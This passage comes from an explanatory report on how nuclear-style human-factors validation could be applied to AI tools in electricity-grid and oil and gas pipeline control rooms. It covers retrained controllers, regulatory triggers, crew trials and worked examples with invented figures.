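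AI4REALNET has planned a more substantial evaluation. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for assessing operators' workload, trust and experience of the interface. The plans also include simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures to test whether the AI can handle them. Because these are plans for measurement, they don't yet show that people make better decisions with the assistant.

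I would most like to see a trial in which the tool sometimes gives bad recommendations. If nearly all of them were good, operators could score well by approving everything, as students could have in the NRC's experiments on automated procedures. The trial would need enough bad recommendations, in believable circumstances, to compare operators' decisions with and without the tool. CAISO, at least, has the facilities for such a trial, since its training simulator has 18 operator consoles.

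Utilities may also struggle to learn from ordinary use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. After the fire at Chooz, computer records corrected EDF's account of the crew's actions. Without such records, a utility could not tell whether an operator had ignored the AI's good advice or followed its bad advice.

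### Who could require a test

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the main grid, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. NERC notes that the legal definition of that grid includes the "control systems necessary for operating" it, so a standard could probably cover an AI tool in the control room. NERC's security standards already affect such tools, and ERCOT, for example, says they limit its use of cloud computing. But no NERC standard requires a company to test an AI adviser with representative crews before using it.

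The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration regulates pipeline control rooms. When a company replaces its control software, the rules cover the design of the displays and require checks that they match the equipment in the field. The company must also test leak-detection software, but the test mainly shows whether the software detects a leak, and at Marshall the failure came after the alarms had sounded. A 2022 rule requires companies to close the valves on many newer lines within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The limit doesn't cover the time taken to identify the rupture, which was 17 hours at Marshall.

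Both bodies have general rules on training, and the pipeline regulator also has rules on fatigue and alarm management. Neither has an equivalent of the NRC's integrated system validation, so an American grid or pipeline company can introduce an AI adviser without first showing a federal regulator how its operators perform with it.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity or gas. Developers must manage the risks of these systems, test them, and design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Companies that use the systems must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee them.

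These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). DLA Piper includes critical infrastructure among the uses affected, so European grid companies are not yet subject to them either.

Even then, the Act will not require a simulator trial with working crews. Developers of these systems can generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body like the NRC reviewing the evidence first. How the Act treats a tool will also depend on whether it counts as a safety component. Software that disconnects lines to prevent a cascading blackout probably would, but a tool that sorts maintenance requests might not, even if a missed conflict could lead to the same blackout. Oil pipelines are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure.

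## Validating operators of a controller that keeps being retrained

A retrained controller is a control or advisory system whose developer updates its learned parameters after it enters service. Even if a regulator required a company to test this kind of AI tool with its crews, the result would apply only to the version those crews had used.

An integrated system validation (ISV) covers a particular combination of people, interface, procedures and automation. Replacing a panel visibly changes that combination. Retraining the controller can also change it, by altering when the controller acts, what it shows and when it hands control back to a person, but every screen looks the same as before. The operators then apply habits they learned with the old controller to one that behaves differently.

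### How a better controller can make a control room worse

Developers retrain models because conditions change and no longer match the training data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives medical examples, but power grids change too. A demand forecaster trained before a region installed thousands of batteries will probably be less accurate afterwards.

A newer version of a model isn't always better. Hatherley notes that extra training data can reduce a model's accuracy, and that changing only the order of the data can produce a substantially different model. Two control rooms that retrain their own copies on local data may end up with tools that give different advice in the same situation.

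People learn from experience when to rely on a tool. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which software updates disrupted what users had learned, and the joint performance of users and software fell sharply until the users adjusted.

This can happen even when the software improves, as in this invented example. A tool sorts 1,000 pipeline alarms into harmless and serious. The old version misjudges 100 of them, all while pumps are starting. Controllers know this weakness, so they check those alarms themselves and catch 90 of the mistakes, and 10 get through. The new version misjudges only 50, but it does so while valves are moving, when controllers trust it. They catch 5 and miss 45, so more than four times as many mistakes get through as before, even though the tool makes half as many. Controllers might let only 5 through once they have noticed and learned the new pattern.

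Operators may be slow to adjust their trust after a controller is retrained. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which simply announcing an update helped repair trust after a failure. Announcing an update is easy, but operators still won't know from the announcement where the new mistakes are.

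### Three updates under the NRC's triggers

In NUREG-0711, the NRC calls for validation when a modification may change operators' tasks, change the pace, complexity or workload of those tasks, or affect interfaces and procedures in ways that may degrade performance. A plant may not need validation if the change to tasks is so minor that it should hardly affect workload or the likelihood of error. The tests must cover any performance that the modification affects, "even when the HSIs [human-system interfaces] are not modified." The NRC had changes to plant equipment in mind, but the wording fits retraining well.

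The tests can also be narrower than those for a new control room. They need to cover only the tasks the modification affects, and should check whether old habits interfere with the new design.

An imaginary controller runs the pumps on an oil pipeline, raises leak alarms and hands over to a person when it can't control the pressure. Its developer updates it three times.

**Accuracy only.** The new version predicts pressure with an average error of 2 percent instead of 3. The company could reasonably skip a crew test if alarms and handovers stay the same, but it has to check that they do. For example, if the controller hands over whenever its confidence falls below a set level, better predictions could unintentionally cut handovers from 20 a month to 5. The company also has to check where the remaining errors fall, because an average can hide the problem in the alarm example.

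The old version sounds a leak alarm 3 minutes after a rupture. Controllers need 12 minutes to confirm the leak and close the valves, so they finish in 15 of the 20 minutes available, leaving the required 5-minute margin. The new version waits for more data and sounds the alarm after 6 minutes. This cuts the margin to 2 minutes, so the company can reject the update without a crew test. An earlier alarm would increase the calculated margin, but it might also bring more false alarms, and controllers might then take longer to believe a real one. Because an earlier alarm would change the demands of the task, the company would need to measure its effect with crews.

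The old version of the controller hands control to the operator when pressure reaches 90 percent of the limit, and the new one waits until 97 percent. If pressure is rising by 1 percent of the limit a minute, the operator used to have 10 minutes to act and now has 3. Handovers also become rarer, so operators get less practice, as Bainbridge warned. Because this update changes the operator's task, the company would have to revise its task analysis, procedures and training before testing crews again.

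### Monitoring after the validation

The last of the NRC's twelve elements is human performance monitoring. A plant starts tracking how well its people perform when fuel is first loaded, to be confident that the conclusions of the ISV still hold and that later changes have not seriously reduced safety. It watches the most important actions most closely and investigates the causes of any decline. Much of the evidence can come from simulator training, because real emergencies are rare.

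The NRC does not intend plants to repeat the full validation periodically. That is reasonable if the design stays the same between recorded modifications, because the main risk is then that people lose their skills. With a retrained controller, performance could also decline because the software has changed. A company can tell these causes apart only if it records which version was running each time it measures performance.

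Ordinary operating data can also be ambiguous. If operators reject 20 of 200 recommendations in one month and 5 of 200 after an update, the advice may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking it. A simulator exercise with some deliberately bad recommendations could show which happened.

The NRC also warns about modernizing a plant through many small modifications. Each causes little disruption, but together they can make the interface inconsistent, and staff may get so little training that they use the new systems badly or not at all. Retraining a controller frequently carries a similar risk, and operators may not know that anything has changed.

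### Four years of preparation, or a month

Leitner and Miller's team started preparing the Olkiluoto 3 validation in 2015 and carried it out in 2019, with twelve trials planned at one a day. A developer that retrained a controller every month would have released about 48 versions in those four years.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a company could reuse most of the preparation, though the trials would be harder to reuse. Twelve trial days a month would take up more than half of working days. The NRC's guidance also rules out reusing participants, so if a control room with seven crews used six for the first version, it would have one left for the next.

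Training is another obstacle. If crews needed three weeks of practice to reach the stable performance that the NRC wants before trials, the company would have about one week to test them before the next version arrived. Because an ordinary ISV takes place after performance stabilizes, it would also miss the drop right after an update, when the danger may be greatest. The company would have to test some crews in the first few days as well.

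### Approving the updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with this by reviewing a manufacturer's plan for updates instead of every update. Under its nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit this plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

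The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Its examples include software for patient monitoring and ventilator settings, which are fairly similar to control-room alarms and controls. FDA slides on plans for devices in general add that the acceptance criteria should be set in advance. This has an advantage over judging each change individually, as nuclear plant owners do under 10 CFR 50.59, because the manufacturer commits to a standard before it has a new version to defend.

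Under the FDA's draft guidance for devices in general, changes to control mechanisms or operating principles are mostly unsuitable for such plans, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. By analogy, a plan for the pipeline controller could cover better pressure predictions, and perhaps alarm timing within stated limits, but probably not a new handover rule. The plan would also need criteria for how crews perform, since accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem in the alarm example.

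The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. After a "substantial modification", the provider must have the system assessed again as if it were new. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or changes its intended purpose. *Recital 128* exempts systems that keep learning in service if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start.

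*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, treats routine retraining on similar new data as a grey area. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines when CERRE published the paper in June. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include human oversight, so if retraining made a controller hand over to operators later, that could arguably be a substantial modification even if the controller became more accurate.

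CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition lets them avoid later assessments, so a regulator should ask whether the provider tested the extremes it claims to cover.

Updating one system can also affect others that have not been updated. In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may get worse. The combination has changed, even though neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A grid company could cause the same problem by retraining a demand forecaster whose output is used by software that advises on overloaded lines. An ISV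 would be more likely to catch this than a plan for a single component, because it tests crews using all the systems together.

### Frozen and still-learning systems in aviation

In its roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls for separate methods for "learned" AI, which is static, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that the safety of learned AI can be assured during system design and validation. Learning AI may adapt in ways that reduce its performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

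FAA slides on the roadmap, made for the agency's research advisers, describe learned AI as producing deterministic algorithms, which give the same output for the same input (FAA, 2024). This matters for crew tests because, if two crews respond differently to the same scenario, testers using a frozen system can rule out a change in the system between trials.

A controller with monthly releases changes over the course of a year, even though it stays fixed between releases. According to flyingforaliving's aviation newsletter *Static vs. Dynamic*, each retrained version of a learned system would go through safety assurance again, which can take weeks or months. If so, monthly retraining would often leave too little time for that assurance.

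The NRC has published less on this question. Morrow and Hughes Green expect some reactor systems to become more adaptive and report that the agency is updating its guidance on changes to important human actions. They do not propose a test for retrained software.

### Freezing, limiting and retesting the controller

The simplest protection is to freeze each version and release new ones less often. Suppose a company can run 24 crew trials a year, all of them independent and all successful. The fewer versions it releases, the more it learns about each one:

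| Releases per year | Trials per version | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 6 | 39% |
| 2 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 24 | 12% |

The company can't simply combine results from trials of different versions, for the same reason that a nuclear plant can't combine results from different stages of a design. But if the company freezes a version for a year, that version may become inaccurate as the grid or pipeline changes. Freezing also doesn't prevent mistakes in the update itself, such as the wrong values EDF loaded into its core-protection software.

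Another option is to put limits on the controller in separate software that nobody retrains. On the pipeline, this software could hand control to the crew at 90 percent of the pressure limit, whatever the learned part recommended, and sound an alarm within 4 minutes of a set imbalance between the oil entering and leaving. The company could then test crews at the limits instead of testing them on every version. Alarm timing, false alarms and handover pressure would each have an upper and a lower limit, giving eight combinations of extremes, and three trials of each would use up the year's 24 trials.

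Those results would remain relevant as long as later versions stayed within the limits. This is probably the best way to reconcile retraining with validation, but it assumes that crews do no worse between the extremes than at them, which could be wrong if the changes themselves confuse people. Limits are also hard to write for advice, because although software can enforce a handover pressure, it can't easily check whether an alarm summary has left out an important alarm.

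The company can check whether a version has stayed within its limits by running it through a fixed set of recorded or simulated events, called regression scenarios, and comparing the results with the previous version's. This needs no crew and could run overnight. The company should compare the results case by case, since a better average can hide new mistakes. A report from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, proposes comparing individual answers, among other methods, to judge whether a modified general-purpose AI model counts as a new one.

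Regression scenarios cover only the events their writers thought of, and developers may end up tuning the controller to them, so testers should keep some scenarios secret. Developers can also try to make new versions behave like old ones. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) reports that most existing methods for doing this use the old model as a reference when training the new one. That work concerns image search, where the aim is to keep stored data usable. Preserving everything an operator has learned to expect is much harder.

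None of these checks shows how people respond, so the company still needs to test crews periodically, most obviously during regular simulator training. The tests should include both familiar faults and deliberate controller errors, and some should take place soon after an update. If a regression run shows later alarms, different handovers or errors in new places, the company should run an extra crew test before release.

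### When is a changing system "validated"?

Nuclear specialists have already argued about whether validation can continue once a plant is running. The group drafting the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's proposal for validation in stages included operation as the final stage, but some outside experts objected. They saw validation as closely tied to the regulator's or owner's decision on whether a system may go into service, and under what conditions. If validation never ended, it would be unclear when a system had been "validated".

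The experts generally agreed, however, that operating experience could be useful for validation, and the drafting group kept the final stage. Operation provides evidence that is hard to get from a simulator, such as how people perform after years with the same system, and it can prove earlier assumptions wrong.

The objection is stronger for a retrained controller, because there may never be a final design to approve. A company could describe its controller as "under continuous validation" for years without anyone deciding that a particular version was fit for use. But if validation ended at start-up, the evidence would soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

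One solution is to separate the decision to approve a version of the controller from the monitoring. Someone outside the development team would make that decision, specifying the version, its limits and the scenarios that crews had handled. Monitoring could justify withdrawing a version and returning to its predecessor, but not approving a new one. This independence would be hard to maintain. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency expects most organizations to struggle to keep a fully independent team through several stages of a single project, and a retrained controller would need one for as long as it was in service.

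## Which nuclear validation practices could work for grids and pipelines

A grid or pipeline company could adopt seven practices from the nuclear industry for its AI tools, whether or not it retrains them. It could arrange independent testing, list important human actions, test the time margin for manual backup, run representative crews on a full simulator, set criteria in advance, track discrepancies, and monitor performance in service.

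Few sources compare these industries directly. Boring's *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* offers a staged test process, developed for nuclear plants, as a template for other safety-critical industries. Morrow and Hughes Green look to aviation, shipping, offshore energy and space, mainly for lessons that nuclear plants could use. The judgements below are therefore inferences from nuclear evidence and existing grid and pipeline rules, and a good trial in a grid control room could overturn them.

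### How a grid differs from a reactor

A reactor that can cool itself is safe once its crew has shut it down, but a grid has no equivalent safe state because it must keep supplying its customers. Operators can protect overloaded lines by disconnecting customers, but that causes some of the harm they are meant to prevent. A test of a grid control room therefore has to count both slow responses and needless disconnections as errors.

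A nuclear validation also covers one control room under one owner. On a grid, an order may pass from a reliability coordinator to a transmission operator, and then to a local control centre or a dispatcher in charge of several power plants. An AI tool that gives good advice in one control room can still cause trouble if people elsewhere in this chain misunderstand the order. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, a mandatory standard, quotes the federal energy regulator, FERC, as saying that leaving local control centres out of the training rules created a "reliability gap". FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) extended those rules to some staff at local control centres and central dispatch desks.

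The grid's configuration changes daily as equipment goes out of service for maintenance, so the configuration a crew practised on may no longer be in use a week later.

Grid companies need certification, although no regulator licenses their control rooms as the NRC licenses a reactor. According to *Organization Certification* by MRO, one of NERC's regional bodies, a material change that may affect real-time operations can lead to a new review. Replacing the main control software is among the most common triggers. FERC has also directed NERC to propose minimum certification criteria that include checks of a company's tools, personnel and facilities. These reviews are probably the easiest place to add a crew test, but adding an AI adviser alongside existing software might not trigger a review.

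NERC already requires a transmission operator to get its reliability coordinator's approval for its plan to restore power after a blackout, and to resubmit the plan before certain permanent changes to the grid. This approval covers the plan, not the crew's performance, but the coordinator could review crew-test results in the same way.

### Important actions and their deadlines

Grid companies already keep lists of tasks, although they don't start from risk and accident analyses as nuclear applicants do. NERC's training standard requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to list their real-time reliability tasks using a documented method, and to review the list every year. Pipeline companies must define what controllers do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions.

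These lists are useful starting points, but they exist for training and management, and the rules don't require companies to rank the tasks by the consequences of failure. The lists could easily omit work that an AI tool creates, such as noticing that its advice is out of date. The NRC includes replacing automatic actions with manual ones among the changes that may need a human factors review. When an AI tool fails, its work also becomes manual, but without warning. The practice therefore carries over with two changes. The company would mark the tasks its emergency plans depend on, and add what operators must do if each tool stops, responds late or gives bad advice.

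The time-margin test needs more work. The ANS standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track time-limited actions. For manual actions during fires, the NRC wants timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as possible. Even so, the time available and the time required are both uncertain, and commenters on the NRC's guidance for manual backups asked for help with that uncertainty.

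On a grid, the time available also depends on the weather, the load and which lines are out for maintenance. A deadline from one simulated afternoon would be of little use, so the company would have to calculate the margin for a range of conditions and state which of them leave no margin.

### Testers, simulators and pass marks

Grid and pipeline companies can adopt the nuclear practice of using independent testers unchanged, because the testers can come from the company's own staff. Current grid practice is looser. NERC accepts a supervisor's check sheet as evidence that an operator can perform a task. That may be adequate for judging one operator, but a supervisor who helped choose an AI tool is poorly placed to judge the tool. A small utility may have nobody who is both qualified and independent, but it could exchange testers with a neighbouring utility if both can protect confidential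 network information.

Full-scope simulation carries over only in part. NERC requires companies responsible for limits whose violation could start a cascading blackout to train operators for emergencies using simulation technology. These companies therefore have some of what they need, but a training simulator may not include the new AI tool and is meant to test operators rather than the tool. To test the tool, the company would have to connect it to the simulator and reproduce the control room's whole interface.

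A grid operator testing its control room could not realistically simulate every other control room in the region. Testers could instead play the reliability coordinator and the power plants from scripts, as they play outside callers in a nuclear validation. That would test how the crew gives and receives orders, but it would miss mistakes the other organizations might make.

Setting criteria in advance is easier. NERC's guidance already advises companies to describe good performance in measurable or observable terms, such as bringing the system's load back within its normal limits. A grid company can also benchmark crews using the AI tool against crews working as they do today. The practice carries over unchanged, as long as the criteria penalize needless disconnections.

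### Keeping track of faults and performance

Discrepancy tracking requires few resources and can be applied to grids and pipelines unchanged. The NRC counts a function missing from the new system as a discrepancy even if operators got it by using the old system in a way its designers never intended. This rule is useful for AI tools because they may replace a screen that operators had found other uses for.

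The main difficulty is repair. A model's tendency to misjudge one kind of fault is harder to correct than a wrong label, which a company can fix in an afternoon. The company may have to limit where operators use the tool, or retrain the model and check for new mistakes.

In-service monitoring needs to change because the existing checks are too slow. NERC requires companies to verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task, and to verify it again within six months if the task changes. A tool that changes a task in January could be in use until July before anyone checks whether the operators have adapted. For an important action, the company should check before the change or within days of it, and record which version of the tool was running.

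California's grid operators had to make several difficult decisions in six weeks of summer 2026, so a grid company could probably collect evidence from real events much faster than a nuclear plant can.

### A tool that freezes at the evening peak

In August 2003, alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working. The utility's operators didn't notice, and they learned too late that their lines were failing. The blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people. The example below involves a similar failure, but all its details and numbers are invented.

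A transmission company has an AI tool that reads the results of contingency analysis and recommends changes to power plants' output. At 6 p.m. on a hot day, the tool's data feed freezes, and the screen still shows that no action is needed. Then a line fails. The grid still works, but losing one more line would overload another. The company assumes that operators have 30 minutes to remove this risk.

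The operators must notice that the advice is out of date, check the grid's condition through a source that doesn't use the frozen feed, and order the right plants to change their output. If the plants can't respond in time, the operators must disconnect some customers.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice that the advice is out of date | 6 min |
| Check the grid through an independent source | 5 min |
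| Choose the plants and give the orders | 4 min |
| Plants shift 80 megawatts, at 10 megawatts a minute | 8 min |
| Total | 23 min |

The worst plausible single mistake is calling the wrong plant, which takes 6 minutes to correct, so the company sets its margin at 6 minutes. The action passes because the operators have 7 minutes left.

On another evening, the plants might have to shift 120 megawatts. That would take 12 minutes and leave a margin of 3 minutes, so the same crew with the same tool would fail. The action passes only when the shift is 90 megawatts or less. The company could make it an operating rule that operators reduce the load on the lines beforehand whenever the loss of a line would require a larger shift. The rule would still apply after the grid's configuration changed, as long as the company recalculated the size of the shift each day and the other times still held.

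To test the human part of the estimate, the company runs six crews of three operators through three scenarios each:

- The tool freezes, as described above.
- The tool works but recommends the wrong plant, because it has the wrong limit for a line.
- The tool correctly recommends disconnecting customers, and no other action would be fast enough.

The last scenario stops crews from passing simply by distrusting everything the tool recommends. Testers who had no part in choosing the tool vary the order of the scenarios and play the people outside the room. To pass, a crew must secure the grid within 24 minutes, which preserves the 6-minute margin, and must disconnect customers in the last scenario but in no other. The testers also record how long each crew takes to notice the problem, but use that time only for diagnosis.

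Suppose all six crews cope with the frozen tool. The chance of this result would be less than 2 percent if half of all crews couldn't cope with the failure, but 53 percent if one crew in ten couldn't. A pass is therefore good evidence against a disastrous design, but weak evidence that the design is reliable. It also wouldn't apply to another company's operators or a later version of the tool.

Failing a validation test might be more useful than passing it. If two crews took 12 minutes to notice a frozen screen, a grid or pipeline company could add an alarm for old data and repeat the scenario.

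### Pipelines can usually stop

A pipeline controller who suspects a rupture can usually stop the pumps and close the valves, which makes a pipeline more like a reactor than a grid. Controllers can therefore follow a simple rule of stopping when in doubt and restarting only after someone has ruled out a leak. At Marshall, Enbridge's staff restarted the pipeline without ruling one out.

But stopping a pipeline can leave a refinery or an airport short of fuel, and closing a valve too quickly can send a damaging pressure surge along an oil line. A long interruption on a gas line can leave homes without heating and power plants without fuel, which affects the grid as well. Companies should measure false stops too, but punishing controllers for them would encourage the behaviour seen at Marshall.

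Of the seven practices, the time-margin test has the closest match in existing pipeline rules, which set a 30-minute limit for closing certain newer valves. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, cites the Enbridge spill and a slow, 95-minute response to an accident at the Californian utility PG&E. Slides published by the National Academies describe drills that test whether companies can meet the limit. A company that fails a drill has seven days to put in place another way to shut off the line and 12 months to comply.

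This is already a timed test with a pass mark and a deadline for correction, but the time limit starts only when someone identifies the rupture. An AI leak detector would mainly affect the time before that. To test the detector, a company would have to start timing at the simulated rupture and include false alarms, so that controllers had to decide which alarms to believe.

PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety: Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009) introduced requirements to give controllers suitable training, tools and procedures. eCFR's *Control room management*, the current rule for oil and other hazardous liquids, requires companies to test any backup control system and their communication plan for manual operation, and to check each controller's workload, about once a year. Every month, they must look for false alarms, suppressed alarms and readings that someone has overridden for too long.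 After a reportable accident, they must review whether the control room contributed.

The monthly check is already a limited form of discrepancy tracking. A company could also use it to track bad AI recommendations with little extra effort. The rule on training is less suitable for validation because it allows tabletop exercises, in which controllers talk through a fault. Such an exercise can't show how long they would take to notice a bad recommendation on a real screen.

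Rules also work only if companies follow them. In 2016 slides, the Texas pipeline regulator listed two past concerns about how companies learned from experience: they had not considered lessons from other organizations, and they had kept poor records (Herrin, 2016, in *Control Room Management*). Companies submit their control-room procedures to the regulator only on request, so the regulator probably wouldn't see the results of a crew test unless inspectors asked for them.

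| Practice | Nearest existing practice | Grids | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing important actions | Task lists for grid training; defined roles for pipeline controllers | With changes: mark critical tasks and add tool failures | With the same changes |
| Time-margin test | Pipeline valve drills | With changes: cover a range of grid conditions | With changes: start the clock at the rupture |
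| Independent testers | Supervisors' checks of grid operators | As it is | As it is |
| Full-scope simulation with representative crews | Simulator training at some grid companies; simulator or tabletop training for pipelines | With changes: simulate one control room and play the others | With changes: use a simulator that includes the AI tool |
| Criteria set in advance | NERC's advice on measurable tasks; the 30-minute valve limit | As it is | As it is |
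| Discrepancy tracking | Monthly pipeline alarm checks | As it is | As it is |
| Monitoring in service | Grid checks within six months of a task change; yearly pipeline workload checks | With changes: check sooner and record the version | With the same changes |

All seven practices can be used at least in part. The idea of approving a complete and fixed system once does not carry over to grids at all, because a grid is never complete or fixed.

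### The case against borrowing from nuclear power

Cost is the most obvious objection, but a company can scale validation to the risk, as nuclear plants do. A validation on the scale of Olkiluoto 3's would make no sense for software that sorts maintenance requests. *A Graded Approach to the Human Factors Validation* (Joe and Hanes, 2019) describes a graded validation of new turbine controls at four of Duke Energy's nuclear units. Such controls are not safety equipment, and guidance on validating them is limited, so these projects have to settle how independent the testers should be and how many scenarios are enough. Grid companies would face much the same questions.

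In the grid example, 18 one-hour trials with three operators would take 54 operator-hours. The company could fit many of these hours into its regular simulator training, although connecting the tool to the simulator would probably cost more than the trials. For a tool whose errors only waste a little money, a list of important actions and a fault log would be enough.

A better objection to testing is that it delays a tool's benefits. If a tool would prevent four overloads a year and cause one, waiting six months to use it would result in one and a half more overloads. But the company would have to know both numbers beforehand to make this calculation, and it needs tests with operators to estimate how often they would make a mistake by following the tool.

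Testing earlier can also shorten the delay. Boring suggests evaluating still images of the screens when the design is about 30 percent complete and a working prototype at about 70 percent, with an optional rehearsal before the final validation. Crew tests also don't appear to have been the main cause of delay at Oconee or Olkiluoto 3.

The most serious objection is that validation can give false assurance. Boring cites Fuld's criticism that one set of test results may not generalize to every later situation, and this is a bigger problem for a grid than for a reactor. Managers might treat six successful crews as proof of safety and cut staff or stop maintaining the older software that operators need as a backup. A company can reduce this risk by attaching limits to the result, such as the 90 megawatts in the example, and by keeping the automatic devices that disconnect overloaded lines whatever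 the AI recommends.

That does not fully answer the objection, because even nuclear plants have little direct evidence that validation results predict performance in service. A grid company could find out sooner whether they do, because its operators face difficult hours every summer. Within a few years, it could compare how quickly crews caught the tool's mistakes on the simulator and on the real grid.
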